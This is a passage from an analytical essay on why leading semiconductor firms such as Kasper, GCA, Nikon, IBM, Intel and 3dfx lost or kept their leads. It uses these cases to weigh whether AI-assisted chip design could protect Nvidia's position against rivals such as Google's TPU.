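Kasper Instruments, for example, sold about half of all contact aligners in 1973. These machines pressed the mask against the wafer and sometimes damaged both. Kasper added a setting that left a small gap between them. The mechanism that set the gap now had to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer, whereas its accuracy had hardly mattered in a contact aligner, but Kasper modified it only slightly. When customers complained that the mechanism was inaccurate, Kasper blamed many of the problems on errors in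 processing the wafers, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with its contact aligners. Kasper then examined Canon's much better machine and decided it was "merely a copy" of its own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

GCA made a similar mistake about Nikon's stepper. GCA's engineers worked in departments organised by component, so few were responsible for understanding how the lens and the rest of the machine affected each other.

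Arrow's replacement effect could also make leaders slow to pursue a radical change. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) tested this explanation against the organisational one and found support for both. Established companies put more of their effort into small improvements than newcomers did. When they did attempt something radical, their research was less productive than the newcomers', which weak incentives can't explain.

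The same thing later happened to Nikon, though more slowly. ASML started in the Netherlands in 1984 and was a minor competitor for years. In 2001 it introduced a machine with two tables, which could measure one wafer while printing another. If measuring takes 15 seconds and printing takes 25, the second table raises output from 90 wafers an hour to 144. ASML passed Nikon at about this time. It then moved faster than Nikon to put water between the lens and the wafer, which allows finer patterns.

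Extreme-ultraviolet lithography secured ASML's lead over Nikon and Canon. ASML needed about two decades and many billions of dollars to make it work in volume production, which began around 2019. Intel, TSMC and Samsung shared the risk by buying shares in ASML in 2012 and helping to pay for the research. Nikon and Canon had dropped out by then. Nikon made far more of its machines itself, while ASML bought its lenses from the German company Zeiss and many other parts from specialists, which let it draw on the best work of several industries.

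### Foundries

TSMC has led the foundry business since more or less creating it in 1987. Its share of the market is now about 70%, but around 2000 its Taiwanese rival UMC was close behind. Both companies then had to switch from aluminium to copper wiring. UMC worked with IBM, while TSMC developed its own process and had it ready sooner. UMC never caught up, and in 2018 it stopped trying to develop the most advanced processes. GlobalFoundries, which had inherited AMD's factories, did the same that year.

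TSMC also trailed Intel in manufacturing technology until about 2018, so it led its market for some thirty years without having the best process in the world. Customers could trust it with their designs because it sold no chips of its own, and having many customers gave it revenue and practice. When Apple chose it to make the main iPhone processor in the mid-2010s, TSMC gained a buyer that would pay for a new process nearly every year.

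TSMC's lead is the industry's best example of a lead that seems to reinforce itself. Each generation of factory costs more than the last, so fewer companies can afford one, and those that remain get more customers to learn from. AI-designed chips played no part in this lead, but they could strengthen it if more designers compete for TSMC's wafers.

### Graphics chips before Nvidia

Few people now remember the companies that led the graphics chip market when Nvidia entered it in the 1990s. S3 sold the most graphics chips for PCs in the mid-1990s but struggled when games moved from flat images to 3D. Nvidia's first chip, released in 1995, failed because it drew objects using curved surfaces, and Microsoft then chose triangles for its Windows graphics standard.

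3dfx took the lead in 3D graphics with its Voodoo card in 1996 and is usually credited with about 80% of the market at its peak. Its programming interface, Glide, was very much like CUDA. Game developers liked Glide because it was fast and simple, but a game written for it ran properly only on 3dfx's cards. Nvidia and others supported Microsoft's Direct3D and the open standard OpenGL instead. As those improved, developers could reach every card with one version of a game, and Glide lost its appeal.

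Nvidia beat 3dfx mainly by designing chips faster. It had several teams working in parallel and aimed to release a new or improved chip every six months, about twice as often as most competitors. 3dfx's chips began to arrive late and without features that Nvidia already offered. 3dfx also bought a graphics card maker, which put it in competition with the card makers that bought its chips, and many of them switched to Nvidia. In December 2000 Nvidia agreed to buy 3dfx's main assets.

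CUDA may be harder to displace than Glide was. Microsoft controlled Windows and wanted games to run on every card, while no single company controls the software of AI data centres. CUDA also supports far more kinds of work than Glide did, and has lasted almost two decades. But 3dfx shows that software lock-in can fail quickly when a leader's hardware falls behind and developers have a decent alternative.

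### Leaders that designed chips on their own computers

IBM and Intel both used their own machines to design the next ones, so they are the closest precedent for Nvidia's use of AI. In *EDA in IBM* (2000), Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, who worked at IBM, say the company's design tools gave it "a significant competitive advantage". The Computer History Museum's *1966* traces IBM's first design automation to the late 1950s.

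The 3081, an early-1980s mainframe, was IBM's first product to rely on simulation to check its logic. Simulation found 84% of the logic errors before IBM built the hardware. IBM then built a special computer, the Engineering Verification Engine, just to simulate new designs. It could run a model of a multiprocessor system at 250 to 1,000 cycles a second, compared with half a cycle a second for software on an IBM mainframe. At the peak, IBM's product teams shared nine of these machines. Later the company simulated its microprocessors on large numbers of its own workstations.

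None of this prevented IBM's decline as the leader of the computer industry. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) attribute the fall of dominant computer companies to "indirect entry". Minicomputers, workstations and PCs first served new kinds of buyer, whom the leader hardly noticed, and entered the leader's market once they had improved. IBM kept its position in mainframes, and its last big direct competitors, Amdahl and Hitachi, left the market around 2000. Good design tools may have helped, but a better explanation is probably that IBM's customers had decades of programs that ran only on its type of mainframe.

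IBM's computers helped other companies design the chips that weakened it. Intel's engineers designed the 386 processor on IBM mainframes, including a 3081, and PCs with 386 chips later took over work that mainframes used to do. Rivals could use IBM's machines because IBM sold them, and they can use Nvidia's GPUs and Vera processors for the same reason.

#### Intel's cycle of 386, 486 and Pentium

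Intel came closer to a real loop, in which each generation of chips helps design the next. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that the engineers were eager to design the 486 on computers with 386 chips, and the Pentium on computers with 486s. Intel also linked idle workstations around the world to run simulations overnight.

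Intel developed much of its design software with the University of California, Berkeley. For the 486, engineers could describe the control logic in a special language and have programs turn it into a finished layout, which had previously taken a lot of manual work. About 100 people designed the chip, which had over four times as many transistors as the 386. Gelsinger and colleagues say that without the software, Intel would have needed a much larger team, and wasn't sure it could afford, find, train and manage one.

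If the loop had made Intel faster and faster, the time between generations should have shrunk. It didn't:

| Processor | Year | Years since the previous one | Transistors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 1982 | 4 | 134,000 | 4.6 times |
| 386 | 1985 | 3 | 275,000 | 2.1 times |
| 486 | 1989 | 4 | 1.2 million | 4.4 times |
| Pentium | 1993 | 4 | 3.1 million | 2.6 times |

Intel used its better tools to design more complicated chips at about the same pace. The tools may well have been essential to keeping that pace. But across four chips, there is no sign of a process that speeds itself up.

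Intel's design tools did not stop AMD from catching up. Intel used its own design language and one of its main layout programs until about 2005, yet AMD's Athlon had matched Intel's processors by mid-2000, according to Goettler and Gordon's measure of quality. When AMD caught up again after 2017, Intel's problem was manufacturing. Pat Gelsinger, who had managed the 486 project, returned as Intel's chief executive in 2021 to fix it and left in 2024 with the job unfinished.

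#### Why in-house tools didn't stay exclusive

Many companies that didn't become lasting leaders also had their own design tools. EEJournal lists General Electric, RCA and Texas Instruments, along with Intel. The museum's *Advanced CAD tools and the shift to the EWS* describes in-house programs on mainframes as normal for chip companies from about 1980. Having such tools can't explain why some of these companies won and others lost, although the tools may have differed a lot in quality.

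The best ideas also got out, in several ways:

- Engineers moved. James Koford worked on design automation at IBM and then joined Fairchild, a chip company in California.
- Berkeley gave its software away. Intel helped pay for the research, and any competitor could use the results.
- Tool makers sold similar programs to everyone. IBM began using automatic logic synthesis in production in 1982, and Synopsys brought its own version to market later in the decade. IBM's head start was therefore about six years.
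- IBM let another company, Quickturn, sell the successors of its simulation machines.

Shared standards also helped erode the leaders' advantage. IBM's in-house design languages were better than the public ones for several years, but Darringer and colleagues report that two open languages, VHDL and Verilog, had completely replaced them by 2000. Intel switched to Verilog five years later. Intel's effort to stay ahead also made it easier for companies like Nvidia to exist, because the methods behind the 486 became, according to Gelsinger and colleagues, the basis of the commercial tools that fabless companies use.

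AI design tools could spread more slowly if developers keep their best models private. But the leading developers earn most of their money by selling access to their models, much as Synopsys earned its money by selling synthesis software. A six-year head start like IBM's would be extremely valuable in today's AI chip market because it would cover several chip generations. But the best AI models have usually been only months ahead of their closest competitors.

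### Which losses better design would have prevented

A leader can lose a head-on race, in which a rival makes a better or cheaper version of the same product, or it can lose because the product or its buyers change. Several cases involve both, so the labels below are matters of judgement.

| Loss | Main cause | Would a lead in chip design have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel in memory | Head-on race in manufacturing | A little |
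| Japanese companies in memory | Head-on race in investment and cost | A little |
| Samsung in memory | New product, HBM | Possibly |
| Perkin-Elmer, GCA and Nikon in lithography | New types of machine | Only if it had revealed what mattered |
| IBM in computers | New buyers | Hardly |
| Intel in phones | New buyers | A little |
| Intel's lost share in servers | Head-on race in manufacturing | A little |
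| 3dfx in graphics | Head-on race in design speed | A lot |

Only 3dfx clearly lost its lead because a rival, Nvidia, designed chips faster. An advantage in using AI to design chips would protect best against this kind of loss. If Nvidia could design each chip in half the time AMD takes, AMD would find it very hard to overtake Nvidia in the same way.

This count is seriously flawed because it includes only leaders that lost. If a design advantage kept a leader ahead, the table would not show it. Intel's tools, for example, may have saved it from several defeats in the 1980s and 1990s. The table is better evidence about the other dangers, which brought down leaders whose engineers were very good at designing the existing product.

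If AI makes chip design cheaper, Nvidia could try many unfamiliar architectures at once and quickly copy a rival's new idea if it worked. Leaders have sometimes survived by copying. In 2003, AMD extended Intel's PC processor design to handle 64-bit programs. Intel had been promoting a different design, but it adopted AMD's approach within about a year and kept its lead.

Kasper, by contrast, had Canon's machine in front of it and didn't see what was new. An AI model trained on Kasper's records of contact aligners would probably have learned to treat processing errors as the likeliest cause of misalignment, so it might have led the engineers to the same wrong answer sooner. A model that can simulate the whole machine from physical principles would have a better chance of detecting that the gap between mask and wafer now mattered. Private records are therefore most useful while the product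 stays the same, and could be a handicap when it changes.

Money does not guarantee protection against such a change either. In 1959, nine established companies (Western Electric and eight vacuum tube makers) received 78% of US government funding for semiconductor research, according to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999). The tube makers had seen the transistor's value early and had large laboratories working on it. But smaller and newer companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild produced the most important advances of those years and took the lead.

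### Where Nvidia falls in the range

Nvidia has led in AI chips for about 14 years if its lead began in 2012, when a neural network trained on two of its gaming cards won a major image-recognition contest. It has led for about 10 years if the lead began in 2016 with the P100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia aimed partly at AI. Either way, its lead has lasted longer than five of the eight leads that have ended, but not as long as any of the three others that continue.

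Six of the eleven leads in the first table reached 14 years, and four of those six lasted about another decade or more, which is mildly encouraging for Nvidia. But there are too few cases to estimate a probability, and they were chosen for their fame. The early leads in lithography and memory were also in small, young markets, where a single product could change who led. Nvidia's market was like that in 2012 but is now one of the largest in the industry, so the longer leads are probably the better comparison.

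Nvidia has also already made one big change, from graphics to AI, which required new chips, new software and a completely different set of buyers. Few of the leaders in the table managed anything similar. Nvidia had about six years to prepare because it released CUDA before most people saw a use for it.

The threat from Google looks a lot like indirect entry. Google spent years improving the TPU on its own services, and now supplies it to companies that would otherwise use more Nvidia GPUs. One difference is that Nvidia has noticed sooner than IBM and Intel did. By the time they noticed, the new computers had their own software and loyal buyers, who no longer wanted a better mainframe or PC processor.
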